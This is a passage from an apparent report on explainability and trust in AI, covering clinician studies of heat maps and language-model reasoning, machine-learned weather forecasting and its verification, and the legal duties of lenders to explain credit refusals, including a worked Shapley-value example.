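When clinicians used the biased model, heat maps improved their accuracy by about 2.3 points, but the confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the study can't rule out a modest benefit or a small harm. It does show that heat maps didn't restore most of the accuracy lost to the biased model, even though they highlighted plainly irrelevant parts of the X-ray. In the bone example, some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

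Jabbour told the university that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. Someone who sees a coloured ribcage may not realise that it means the model has estimated the patient's age. An engineer who found bones highlighted in most of a hundred heat maps from the same model would have much better evidence of a fault.

These figures also give a rough idea of how reliable a system has to be. Without heat maps, clinicians gained 2.9 points from the standard model and lost 11.3 from the biased one. The gains and losses cancel out when about 20% of the advice comes from a biased model, since 0.8 × 2.9 roughly equals 0.2 × 11.3. With heat maps, the break-even point rises to about 33%. Both estimates are uncertain, and half of the advice in the experiment came from biased models, presumably a far larger share than in most hospitals. But a hospital could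 do more for its patients by finding such a bias before installing the system than by relying on clinicians to notice it.

### Written reasons and stated limits

A written argument can give a doctor much more information than a heat map. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 101 US radiologists were given 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. Some worked alone. The others had help from the language model GPT-4, which gave a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

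Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw only its diagnosis. But asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers, which were right in 80% of cases with reasoning and 75% without. The radiologists who saw explanations therefore also received slightly better advice.

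Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. When they used only cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect, but this restriction left out the cases where the format of the advice mattered most. Another analysis used all the cases and adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. It still favoured step-by-step reasoning.

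They conclude that the reasoning helped physicians catch errors, but their figures on wrong advice provide little support for this. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time when they saw step-by-step reasoning, and 25% to 31% of the time when they saw only a diagnosis. When they saw a list of five diagnoses, they followed the first suggestion in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Seeing alternatives apparently did not make them more sceptical of the top one.

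Doctors may do as well with figures on a system's performance as with explanations of its advice. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, 121 participants diagnosed throat infections with help from an AI. One group saw how well the AI performed, another saw how much each symptom had contributed to its advice, and a third saw similar cases. Each group identified between 60% and 62% of the infected patients. With a standard checklist instead of the AI, participants identified 10%.

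Another option is to warn people about a system's weaknesses before they use it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) did this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, with 418 members of the UK public and a system that looks for skin cancer. Each person rated 15 predictions, each shown with scores for the likelihood of melanoma and the prediction's reliability, and a heat map.

Some participants received only a basic introduction. Others also saw examples of confident predictions, uncertain ones or both. A final group saw both kinds and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the result even though the patient's skin had not changed.

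This warning did not reduce trust. On a scale from 0 to 100, the warned group's trust in individual predictions averaged about 73, compared with 67 for the group with the basic introduction. People may trust a system more when its faults are disclosed. But the group that saw both kinds of example without the warning averaged about 71, which was not significantly different from the warned group. The examples may therefore explain most of the increase.

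Ventura and colleagues found that which 15 predictions a person saw explained far more of the variation in calibration than the introduction did. Part of that difference arises because they measured calibration by comparing trust with the system's performance on the cases each person saw. Performance differed between sets of cases, so calibration could differ even if trust did not. For trust itself, the cases explained about 6% of the variation and the introduction added about 5%. Calibration did not improve as people saw more predictions, which is unsurprising because nobody told them which predictions were right.

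### A gap of 47 points

London and Hinton wrote when the accuracy advantage of AI over doctors was often small or hypothetical. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) reports a much larger advantage, from a study that Microsoft published in *Science* that month. Generalist physicians and Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, while the physicians, who could use reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

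In 1,000 of the very hard cases, the system would make 470 more correct diagnoses. The citizens' jurors who chose an unexplained neural network for stroke over a fully explained system did so for a gain of 200. With a gain of 470, a hospital would need a very good reason to reject the system's advice just because the system could not fully explain it.

MAI-DxO also gives doctors more to check than Hinton's imaginary surgeon does. A doctor can see which questions it asked and which tests it ordered, in sequence, and judge whether they were sensible. In the system Microsoft described in 2025, a language model simulates a panel of physicians who propose diagnoses and choose tests. This produces an argument that a doctor can read and check against the patient's results. It doesn't make the underlying neural network interpretable, and a sensible series of tests doesn't prove that the network used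 the results as its text suggests.

The comparison also doesn't measure how well a doctor would do with the system's help. HCPLive's *Using Language Models as Diagnosis Aid Doesn't Improve Physician Accuracy* reports a randomised trial from late 2023 in which physicians with access to a language model diagnosed no more accurately than physicians with conventional resources. Language models have improved greatly since then, but a doctor who rejects a correct diagnosis still gains nothing from it. As systems' lead over doctors in accuracy grows, overruling them will also do more harm unless doctors can tell which answers are wrong.

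### What regulators ask for

US law treats explanation partly as an alternative to regulation. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises clinicians does not count as a medical device if it meets certain conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images. According to the University of Michigan article, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has called on developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it.

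This approach assumes that clinicians who can see a system's reasons will catch its mistakes. Jabbour and colleagues' results are evidence against this, at least for heat maps. Their X-ray models would not have qualified for the exemption, but a clinician might just as easily overlook a flaw in a list of symptoms or laboratory results.

Software that counts as a medical device generally has to meet the FDA's requirements on safety and effectiveness, but no general rule requires it to explain itself. According to *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, a substantial proportion of the AI devices the FDA had cleared or approved by 2021 were black boxes.

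In 2021 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten guiding principles for medical devices that use machine learning. The regulators ask developers to test devices under clinically relevant conditions and, where a person uses the output, to focus on how well the person and the AI perform together. In 2024 they added principles on transparency, under which users should learn a device's purpose, performance and limits, and its logic when available. Neither set is binding.

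Binding US rules often require less evidence than London or Hatherley and colleagues would want. Many devices reach the market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. That route usually doesn't require a trial of whether patients do better when their doctors use the device.

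## Weather forecasting: trust earned by checking predictions

A weather service knows by tomorrow evening whether its forecast of tomorrow's rain was right, while a hospital may need months to find out whether a diagnostic system has helped its patients. Since 2025, several weather services have begun using machine-learned models in their daily forecasting, although these models give no physical reasons for their predictions.

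### Two ways to calculate the weather

Almost every forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's present state, which meteorologists call an analysis. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes one by combining readings from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with a recent short-range forecast (*From observations to forecasts*, ECMWF, 2026). A physics-based model then divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how the air in each box will change over a short time. It repeats the calculation until it reaches the day being forecast, which requires a supercomputer.

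A machine-learned model replaces the equations with a neural network trained on decades of past weather. *AICON* (Göcke, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) describes the one that Germany's weather service, DWD, now uses. AICON takes the state of the atmosphere now and three hours ago, and predicts its state three hours from now. It then starts the next step from that prediction, so a forecast for seven and a half days takes 60 steps.

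If a physics-based model predicts a gale, a meteorologist can find the pressure difference that drove the wind in the model's equations. AICON predicts by combining its inputs with learned weights, and nobody has matched most of those weights to physical processes. About three quarters of them are extra values attached to points and links in the model's grid and learned without any physical definition.

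The contrast is one of degree. AICON's outputs are ordinary temperatures, winds and pressures, so a forecaster can check whether they are consistent with one another. *WP-MIP* (2026) reports that researchers have also located internal representations of particular weather patterns in some AI models, and that developers of physics-based models, too, have to investigate what their models are sensitive to.

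Most machine-learned forecasts also still rely on physics. Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan, in *ECMWF Newsletter #183*, note that the vast majority of these systems learn from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, and start from its analyses. Both come from physics-based models. In November 2026 ECMWF was testing a system that forecasts directly from observations, without an analysis.

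### Better forecasts for less computing

ECMWF had been releasing experimental AI forecasts since October 2023, according to Chantry (2026). On 25 February 2025 it made its AI model operational, running it alongside the physics-based one. ECMWF (2025) reported that the AI model outperformed the physics-based one on many measures, including tropical cyclone tracks, with gains of up to 20%. It also used about a thousandth of the energy to make a forecast.

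In mid-2025 ECMWF added an AI ensemble, a set of 51 slightly different forecasts that shows the range of likely weather. ECMWF says the ensemble runs more than ten times faster than the physics-based system. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* reports improvements of up to 25%, but worse results high in the atmosphere, such as for temperature at roughly 16 km.

Other services report similar savings. Lee (2026) reports in *AI 기상예측 모델, 슈퍼컴퓨터 예보를 넘어섰나* that the US weather agency NOAA introduced a model in December 2025 that produces a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes, using 0.3% of the computing that NOAA's physics-based model needs. Norway's Bris model makes a ten-day forecast in two or three minutes on a single graphics processor, and *Beyond Resolution* (2025) reports that it already predicts temperature more accurately than physics-based systems.

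These savings apply to running a model and exclude the computing needed to train it and to make the analysis. Training AICON took about 2,900 graphics-processor hours, or roughly 15 days on eight processors. That is a small amount of computing for a model that a weather service will use every day.

Weather forecasting is the best evidence so far for the Center for Data Innovation's argument about cost and performance, because the less explainable system was often more accurate and cheaper. But weather services also kept their physics-based models, so they did not have to choose between the two. A hospital that replaced its doctors' reasoning with a black box would be taking a much bigger step.

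AICON's results were also mixed. It forecast most conditions near the ground better than DWD's physics-based model for the first few days, especially in summer, but was worse at forecasting surface pressure beyond about the second day.

### How services check forecasts

A common measure for forecasts given as probabilities is the Brier score. For each forecast, it takes the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, and squares it. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. Suppose two forecasters cover the same four days:

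| Day | Did it rain? | Forecaster A | A's squared error | Forecaster B | B's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 100% | 0 |
| Tuesday | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 100% | 0 |
| Wednesday | No | 60% | 0.36 | 100% | 1 |
| Thursday | No | 10% | 0.01 | 0% | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.12 | | 0.25 |

Both forecasters were on the right side of 50% on three days out of four, but B was certain about Wednesday and wrong. Someone who said 50% every day would also have scored 0.25. The Brier score is "proper", which means forecasters get their best expected score by giving the probability they believe rather than exaggerating it.

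Meteorologists usually compare a forecast's score with that of another forecast. If the old system scores 0.10 and the new one 0.08, the new one has a skill of 1 − 0.08/0.10, or 20%. The same comparison shows that the forecaster from the NIST debate who predicted a dry day every time was useless, despite being right 90 times in 100. That forecaster scores 0.10, which is worse than the 0.09 for someone who said "10% chance of rain" every day.

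DWD checked a full year of AICON's forecasts against measurements from weather stations and balloons. For the first half of that year, it ran the model on past dates. In September 2025 it began running AICON around the clock beside the physics-based model, and for six months its forecasters compared the two almost daily, partly to learn how AICON behaved and build trust in it. They found AICON about as good as the physics-based model for Germany and central Europe, but noticed that it underpredicted strong winds and sometimes overestimated the influence of mountains. DWD put AICON into full use in March 2026.

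People outside the forecasting centres can also check the forecasts. DWD publishes AICON's forecasts openly, and Brightband's *Operational WeatherBench* ranks AI and physics-based models on scores that it updates daily. *TIGGE at 20* (Snell, 2026) describes an international archive that for 20 years has let researchers compare ensembles from different centres.

Checks like these can find a fault without any explanation of the model. Göcke and colleagues compared AICON's rainfall with satellite estimates and found that its forecasts for more than about three days ahead had absurdly heavy rain at the same few points along coastlines. They could not tell why from the comparison. ECMWF had fixed a similar problem in its own model by giving soil moisture less weight in training, but DWD was still looking for a fix in August 2026. Developers still need to know the cause of such errors, even if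 users may need only a record of them.

Good scores can also mislead. A model that predicts a shower 20 km from where it falls is penalised twice, once for rain that didn't come and once for rain it missed, so a model that predicts light rain over the whole area may score better. DWD found that a longer training method reduced many of the average errors in a coarse version of AICON but blurred features smaller than about 1,000 km, so DWD gave up the better scores to keep the detail.

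DWD also gave up exact reproducibility, which is standard for physics-based models, because it would have made AICON much more expensive to run. Anyone investigating a bad forecast may therefore be unable to recreate it to the last digit.

### What makes forecasters trust AI

For *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness* (2024), Cains, Wirz and colleagues interviewed 16 forecasters at the US National Weather Service for about an hour and a half each. Each forecaster examined a prototype that predicted either large hail or the type of storm, and rated its trustworthiness from 0 to 10. Three refused to give a first rating because they knew too little about the prototype. The others' first ratings ranged from 2 to 8.

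The forecasters then read about six aspects of the prototype. Fourteen of the 16 trusted it more after reading how well its past predictions had matched the weather, and the other two said this made no difference. Thirteen trusted it more after reading about the modelling technique, so the study doesn't show that forecasters care only about results. Final ratings ranged from 3.5 to 9.

Forecasters who rated the prototype highly were not necessarily ready to use it. One raised his or her rating from 2 to 8 but still wanted personal experience with the prototype before trusting it further. The same forecaster said of a developer's published study that the model "worked great for wherever the study was done". Hospitals using Epic's sepsis model had reason to be similarly cautious.

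The forecasters disagreed about how much explanation they needed. One didn't need to know what was in a model that performed well, while another distrusted a black box until they had both understood it and seen it in action. Several wanted explanations mainly at the start. One asked for them in training before the storm season, because there is little time to read on the day of a severe storm.

Like the participants in the recruitment experiment, they judged the system by whether its output matched their expectations, in this case about how storms develop. This check catches physically absurd forecasts, but it could also lead them to reject a correct forecast of unusual weather.

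Remes, Køltzow and colleagues (2026), in *Forecaster perspectives on model quality and verification at the Norwegian Meteorological Institute*, held workshops with 50 forecasters and asked those in Bergen and Oslo what it would take to trust AI forecasts as much as physics-based ones. They wanted:

- results at least as good as the existing models', checked against observations
- 6 to 12 months of running both side by side
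- case studies of rare and extreme weather
- clear information about the training data and whether it included extremes
- forecasts that were physically realistic

Most of this list concerns performance, but the Norwegians also considered it critical to understand how a model had been developed and how it worked. The people running the workshops included model developers and verification specialists, which may have steered the discussion towards verification.

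Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model*, report that explanations of a Korean rainfall model increased users' trust in it and made it more useful for decisions. The explanations covered the model's confidence and its past performance in different kinds of rain as well as its reasoning, so the result can't show how much the reasoning contributed.

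Most people never see these checks. In *Met Office finds most of us still won't trust an AI*, Cawley reports Met Office research which found that most people still would not trust an AI weather forecast. This distrust need not slow adoption much, because the weather service chooses the model, and people checking a forecast on their phones may not know which model produced it.

### Weather that has never happened before

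A forecasting model's track record should help least in judging its forecasts of events unlike any in that record. The equations in a physics-based model apply at 41°C just as they do at 39°C, even in a town that has never been hotter than 40°C. This is a physical reason to trust the model in unfamiliar conditions, and there is no equivalent reason to trust a neural network trained only on past weather.

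An early test seemed to confirm the worry. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Zhang and colleagues in which three AI models underestimated how often heat, cold and wind records would be broken, and by how much. ECMWF's physics-based model did better.

But those AI models each gave a single forecast, and they had learned in training to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the town is equally likely to reach 36°C or 42°C. The AI model predicts 39°C, below the record, while a single run of a physics-based model gives either 36°C or 42°C and so sometimes predicts a record. An ensemble can show both possibilities and give the record a 50% chance.

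In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared AI and physics-based ensemble forecasts for 2022. Three days ahead, two AI ensembles had Brier scores for record heat that were 24% and 21% better than those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI ensembles. After a standard statistical correction, the physics-based ensemble's range fell to between 9% and 16%, but its Brier score was still worse than the AI ensembles'.

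Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on the same year and also found them better for heat and cold records at almost every forecast range. For wind, the advantage faded for the most extreme records and for forecasts further ahead. When they re-examined older single forecasts, the ranking of models could reverse depending on which dataset they treated as the true weather. Checking a forecast therefore requires choosing a reference dataset, even in a field with so many measurements.

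These results weaken the argument that only physics-based models can be trusted beyond past experience, at least for temperature. They depend on pooling records from land worldwide, since any one town has too few to test a model. They also provide little evidence about the most violent storms. When Typhoon Sinlaku strengthened rapidly in April 2026, AICON's forecasts of its track became worse than those of DWD's physics-based model, and the winds AICON predicted were far too weak. A forecaster deciding whether to warn a coast about such a storm has good reason to ask what drives each model's prediction.

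### When a track record can replace an explanation

*Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) argues that trust in an AI model depends on being able to predict its behaviour, and that explanations are widely seen as a way to do this. A long enough record of past behaviour can also make prediction possible, if future cases resemble past ones.

Weather is unusually well suited to building such a record. Outcomes arrive within days, thousands of stations measure them, and anyone can compare them with the forecast. The same kind of question comes up every day. The forecast also doesn't change the weather, so forecasters see the outcome whatever they predicted. Many other uses of AI lack at least one of these features:

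| Use | When the outcome appears | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecast | Hours to days | Very little, except where there are few instruments |
| Sepsis warning | Hours to days | Whether a patient treated after a warning would have fallen ill anyway |
| Choosing job applicants | Months to years | How rejected applicants would have performed |
| Parole | Years | Whether people kept in prison would have reoffended |

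Institutions can narrow some of these gaps. A hospital can run a clinical trial, and an employer could hire a few applicants at random to see how they perform. But a parole board can't easily release people at random, and by the time it had several years of results, the system or the population might have changed. People have a greater need for reasons they can examine when nobody can build a reliable track record.

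A rejected job applicant can't use a system's record, however reliable, to find out which fact about her the employer got wrong. A farmer who loses his hay to unexpected rain can complain about the forecast, but he has no decision to appeal.

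## Credit decisions: the legal duty to give reasons and what it costs

A borrower who is refused credit has a decision to appeal, and in the United States and the European Union she generally also has a legal right to learn the reasons for it. The lender's duty to give those reasons applies even if it can show that its model predicts defaults well.

### Reasons on an American refusal letter

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending, entitles people to a written statement of specific reasons when a creditor refuses them credit, closes their account or worsens its terms. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) explained what this means for machine learning in a notice to lenders, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the statement to give the principal reasons. A bank can't just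 tell an applicant that her score was too low or that she didn't meet its internal standards.

The reasons also have to be the ones the bank actually used. The bank that gave low income as the reason when its model relied heavily on the postcode would have broken this rule. If the model counted the age of her car against her, the bank must tell her so, even if she can't see what her car has to do with repaying a loan. It may not tick the closest item on a sample form instead. But it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. In NIST's terms, the rules require explanation accuracy more strictly than meaningfulness.

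The CFPB concluded in the circular that creditors may not use complex algorithms that leave them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. A creditor's failure to understand its own model is no defence. Post-hoc explanations are acceptable only if the creditor can check that they are accurate, and the CFPB warned that such checks may be impossible with less interpretable models.

The CFPB withdrew the circular and 66 other guidance documents on 12 May 2025 in its notice *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). According to the National Consumer Law Center's summary of the notice, the bureau's general reason was that its policy is now not to issue guidance, and it did not question the content of any of the documents. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) describes the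 withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

The Act and Regulation B remain in force, and the rules about the car and the sample form come from the regulation and its official commentary. Lenders no longer have a federal notice stating that using a black-box model is no excuse, but they still risk breaking the law if they send inaccurate reasons. NCLC (2025), the same consumer law centre, advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court.

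States can add their own duties. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that from 1 January 2027 Colorado will require banks to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show people all the data the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct errors. The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Applicants who see the data used to refuse them could, without knowing anything about the model, find that the bank recorded their salary wrongly.

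### The European right to an explanation

The leading European case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her not creditworthy. The agency told her only her score and that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic facts about her. The score indicated very good credit standing, so this information could not explain the refusal.

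The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this is a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, and that a company must give one even if the calculation is complex.

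An expert in Vienna had advised that the agency should disclose its mathematical formula, among other things. The Court ruled that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed account of every step would satisfy the law, because people could not easily understand either. It suggested that the Austrian court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result. This is essentially the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and her colleagues proposed for Europe in 2017.

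The agency had also argued that its method was a trade secret. Under the ruling, a company that makes this claim must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied people access if it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court ruled that EU law doesn't allow such a general exclusion.

The Court's main reason was that people can't effectively contest a decision they don't understand. This argument would hold even if explanations had no effect on trust.

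Two newer laws overlap with the GDPR. The table draws on SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

| Law | Decisions it covers | What a borrower can ask for | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | The procedure and principles applied to her data | In force |
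| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Credit assessments that involve automated processing | A clear explanation, human intervention and a review | Applies from 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on a high-risk system's output, with significant adverse effects | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Uncertain |

In 2023 the Court ruled that a credit agency's score is itself a "solely automated" decision if the lender gives it a determining role, so the GDPR can still apply when an employee signs off on the score. The directive applies whenever automated processing is involved, even if the decision isn't solely automated. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) notes that the two laws use similar language, which makes the GDPR an important guide to what lenders must explain under the directive.

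The AI Act classes most systems that assess creditworthiness as high-risk. An amendment in 2026, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the requirements for such systems to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, places these requirements in Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. It is unclear whether a borrower can use Article 86 before that date. The article is in a different chapter, which suggests that it isn't postponed, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the article that defines them is in one of the postponed sections. Until December 2027, the GDPR and the directive give her most of what Article 86 would.

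### Dividing a refusal among three facts

These laws require explanations but let lenders choose how to produce them. A common choice is SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, cites a survey in which SHAP was among the methods UK financial firms used most.

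Suppose the bank's black box gives each applicant a score, and the bank lends to anyone with at least 650. The woman in the earlier example scores 600. A typical applicant, who has a higher income, more savings and no missed payments, scores 700. Shapley values divide the 100-point difference among her income, her missed payment and her savings.

The bank runs the model on every mixture of her facts and the typical applicant's. With three facts, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 mixtures.

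| Facts taken from her application | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 700 |
| Income | 658 |
| Missed payment | 670 |
| Savings | 700 |
| Income and missed payment | 616 |
| Income and savings | 658 |
| Missed payment and savings | 654 |
| All three | 600 |

Low savings don't lower an applicant's score on their own, but they lower it by 16 points if the applicant has also missed a payment. It isn't obvious which of the two facts those points should be attributed to. Shapley's method adds the facts one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each one makes to the score.

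The three factors can be considered in six orders. Her income lowers the score by 54 points in the three orders where it comes after the missed payment and by 42 points in the other three, an average of 48. Her savings lower it by 16 points in three orders and don't change it in the rest, an average of 8. The missed payment lowers it by an average of 44 points, and the three averages add up to 100.

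The general formula for feature i among n features is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S is any set of features that doesn't include i, |S| is the number of features in it, and v(S) is the score when those features have the applicant's values. The exclamation marks mean factorials, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For income, the sum is −42/3 − 42/6 − 54/6 − 54/3 = −48.

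### A billion mixtures for thirty facts

Each additional feature doubles the number of mixtures, so thirty features produce 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824. At 1,000 scores a second, explaining one refusal would take more than 12 days. Comparing the refused applicant with 100 real applicants instead of one typical applicant would take 100 times as long.

In practice, lenders use shortcuts:

- They can try a random sample of orders. With 30 features, 1,000 orders take about 30,000 runs of the model.
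- KernelSHAP runs the model on a sample of mixtures and fits a weighted linear formula to the scores. The formula's coefficients estimate the Shapley values.
- TreeSHAP works on models built from decision trees, which are common in lending. It uses the structure of the trees to calculate the values exactly without running every mixture.
- They can group related features. Five groups have only 32 mixtures, but the result shows only which group mattered.

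Sampling introduces error. The contributions of her income and her missed payment differ by only four points, so a small sample could rank them in the wrong order. An additive model like the one for pneumonia patients makes most of this work unnecessary, because anyone can read each feature's contribution directly.

### One refusal with different main reasons

A bank can turn these numbers into a letter by matching each feature with a plain phrase, ranking the features that lowered the score and printing the top few. Her letter might list "income too low for the amount requested" first and "recent missed payment" second. It might leave out her savings, which account for only 8 of the 100 points.

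The bank could instead ask which single change to her application would have raised her score the most. A typical income would have raised it from 600 to 654, a clean payment record to 658, and typical savings to 616, so the missed payment now comes first. Neither letter misreports the model, because one divides up the whole gap and the other changes one fact at a time. A counterfactual explanation could mention either her income or the missed payment, since changing either would have taken her past 650.

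The reasons also depend on whom the lender compares her with. The official commentary on Regulation B lets a lender compare a refused applicant with all applicants or with those who only just passed. Suppose people who just passed typically have her income but more savings and no missed payments. Her income then contributes nothing to the gap, which shrinks to 58 points. The missed payment accounts for 50 of them and her savings for 8, so the lender wouldn't list income in the letter.

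Another common method, LIME, makes small changes to the application and fits a simple formula to the resulting scores, which can produce yet another ranking. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that such explanations may misrepresent the model, and that a small change in the data can drastically change the explanation. They add that there is no accepted way to measure whether an explanation is correct. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) scored several methods against the Act's provisions. Methods that were stable and faithful to the model tended to rank near the top, but according to the paper, a high rank doesn't guarantee compliance.

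A lender with several defensible methods for explaining its decisions might choose the one that produces the least embarrassing reasons. Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring lenders to choose a method in advance and use it for every applicant.

### What explanations cost a lender

For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed 20 people who work with AI in finance, including 12 at banks and five at companies that sell AI. The interviews show where the costs arise but provide no monetary figures.

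Computing costs depend on the method and the scale. A project manager at one bank reported no major costs for running explanations, because the bank used AI on a small scale. Managers at a larger operation monitored the number of calls to the model. A developer said that searching for a counterfactual was "very expensive" with a big model.

Slow explanations are less of a problem for refusal letters than for many other uses. American lenders generally have 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant, so they can run the calculation overnight. Staff with a customer waiting need an answer sooner, and one interviewee thought nobody would use a tool that took an hour. In fraud detection, an explanation may have to arrive before a payment goes through.

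Staff time is harder to reduce. One developer's colleagues on the business side couldn't follow his SHAP charts because they were used to regression coefficients, so he had to translate the charts into simpler categories by hand. Another interviewee used language models to put Shapley values into plain words. A third warned that such text may have little to do with what the model did, and wanted people to check it constantly.

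Documentation adds to the work. Supervisors' guidelines typically require banks to record a model's assumptions and limits and have someone independent validate it, according to a review by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues. Buying a model doesn't remove this work. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half the firms reported only partly understanding the AI they used, because it came from other companies. Neither paper estimates what the documentation costs.

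How much a lender must reveal of its trade secrets depends partly on the law. In the United States, the lender's letter reveals only the principal reasons for one decision. In Europe, the Dun & Bradstreet ruling protects some secrets by letting an authority or court see them first, but the company can no longer decide by itself what to withhold.

Applicants can also use explanations to game the score. One interviewee built a credit-card model for a bank in Asia that counted how often customers logged in to its app and used cash machines. If the bank told applicants it had refused them for logging in too rarely, they could log in every day without becoming more likely to repay, and logins would stop being a useful predictor. Paying off a debt would also raise a score, but it makes the borrower more likely to repay. Explanations therefore weaken a model most when it relies on behaviour people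 can easily fake. Neither Evite and colleagues nor Pérez-Cruz and colleagues measured how common such gaming is.

### How finance professionals rank explanations

Evite and colleagues also asked the interviewees to rank accuracy, compliance, ease of understanding, cost and speed. Interviewees treated accuracy and compliance as conditions that a system had to meet before anything else mattered. Ease of understanding determined whether colleagues would adopt the system. Many interviewees ranked cost and speed lower, though one said that a project without a budget "will simply not fly".

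This supports half of the Center for Data Innovation's claim. These professionals put accuracy before explanations, but many put explanations before cost. One said clients would never use a tool again if its answers were inaccurate. The developer of the card model said nobody would use his work if he couldn't communicate what he was doing.

The ranking also understates the importance of explanations, because compliance often requires them. A consultant who certifies AI systems said that a system without explainability wouldn't get approval. So an interviewee who ranked compliance first and ease of understanding third may have counted the explanations that regulators demand as part of compliance, and only those that help colleagues as part of ease of understanding.

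Evite and colleagues didn't analyse the rankings statistically, because the sample was small and they used the exercise mainly to prompt discussion. Most of the institutions were European, where the rules are stricter than in many other places. The study covered only people in the industry. A refused applicant might well rank ease of understanding higher and have no opinion about the bank's costs.

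Two interviewees probably overstated the law when they said that European banking authorities don't allow black-box models in decision-making. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues write that some authorities at least implicitly allow AI models, even for calculating the capital a bank must hold. The Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has used machine learning for this.

### Letting supervisors accept less explanation

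Banking supervisors worry mainly that a faulty model could lead a bank to take risks it doesn't recognise. Existing guidelines often imply, without mentioning explainability, that a bank must understand its models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think banks would find it hard to meet a strict reading of these guidelines with complex AI models, and that banning such models could deprive banks and customers of better predictions.

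They suggest that supervisors allow a model that falls somewhat short on explainability if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. The developer would have to show this by comparing the models in various scenarios. This resembles Rudin's proposal that companies report how well interpretable models do on the same task, except that a supervisor would examine the comparison.

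As safeguards, banks using the exception would repeatedly test whether the model gives stable results, monitor its outputs and keep people in charge of it. Automatic circuit breakers would stop the model in extreme conditions, and banks would have to be ready to withdraw it quickly from the most consequential uses.

The paper suggests allowing models that calculate required capital only for certain kinds of risk, or setting a stricter output floor. A floor limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its measured risk. Under Basel III, the international agreement on bank capital, the floor is 72.5% of the figure from the standard method. If that method gives a bank $100 billion in risk-weighted assets, its models can't take the figure below $72.5 billion. With a floor of 85%, an undetected error in a black box could reduce the figure by at most $15 billion instead of $27.5 billion, and no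 one would have to understand the model to enforce that limit.

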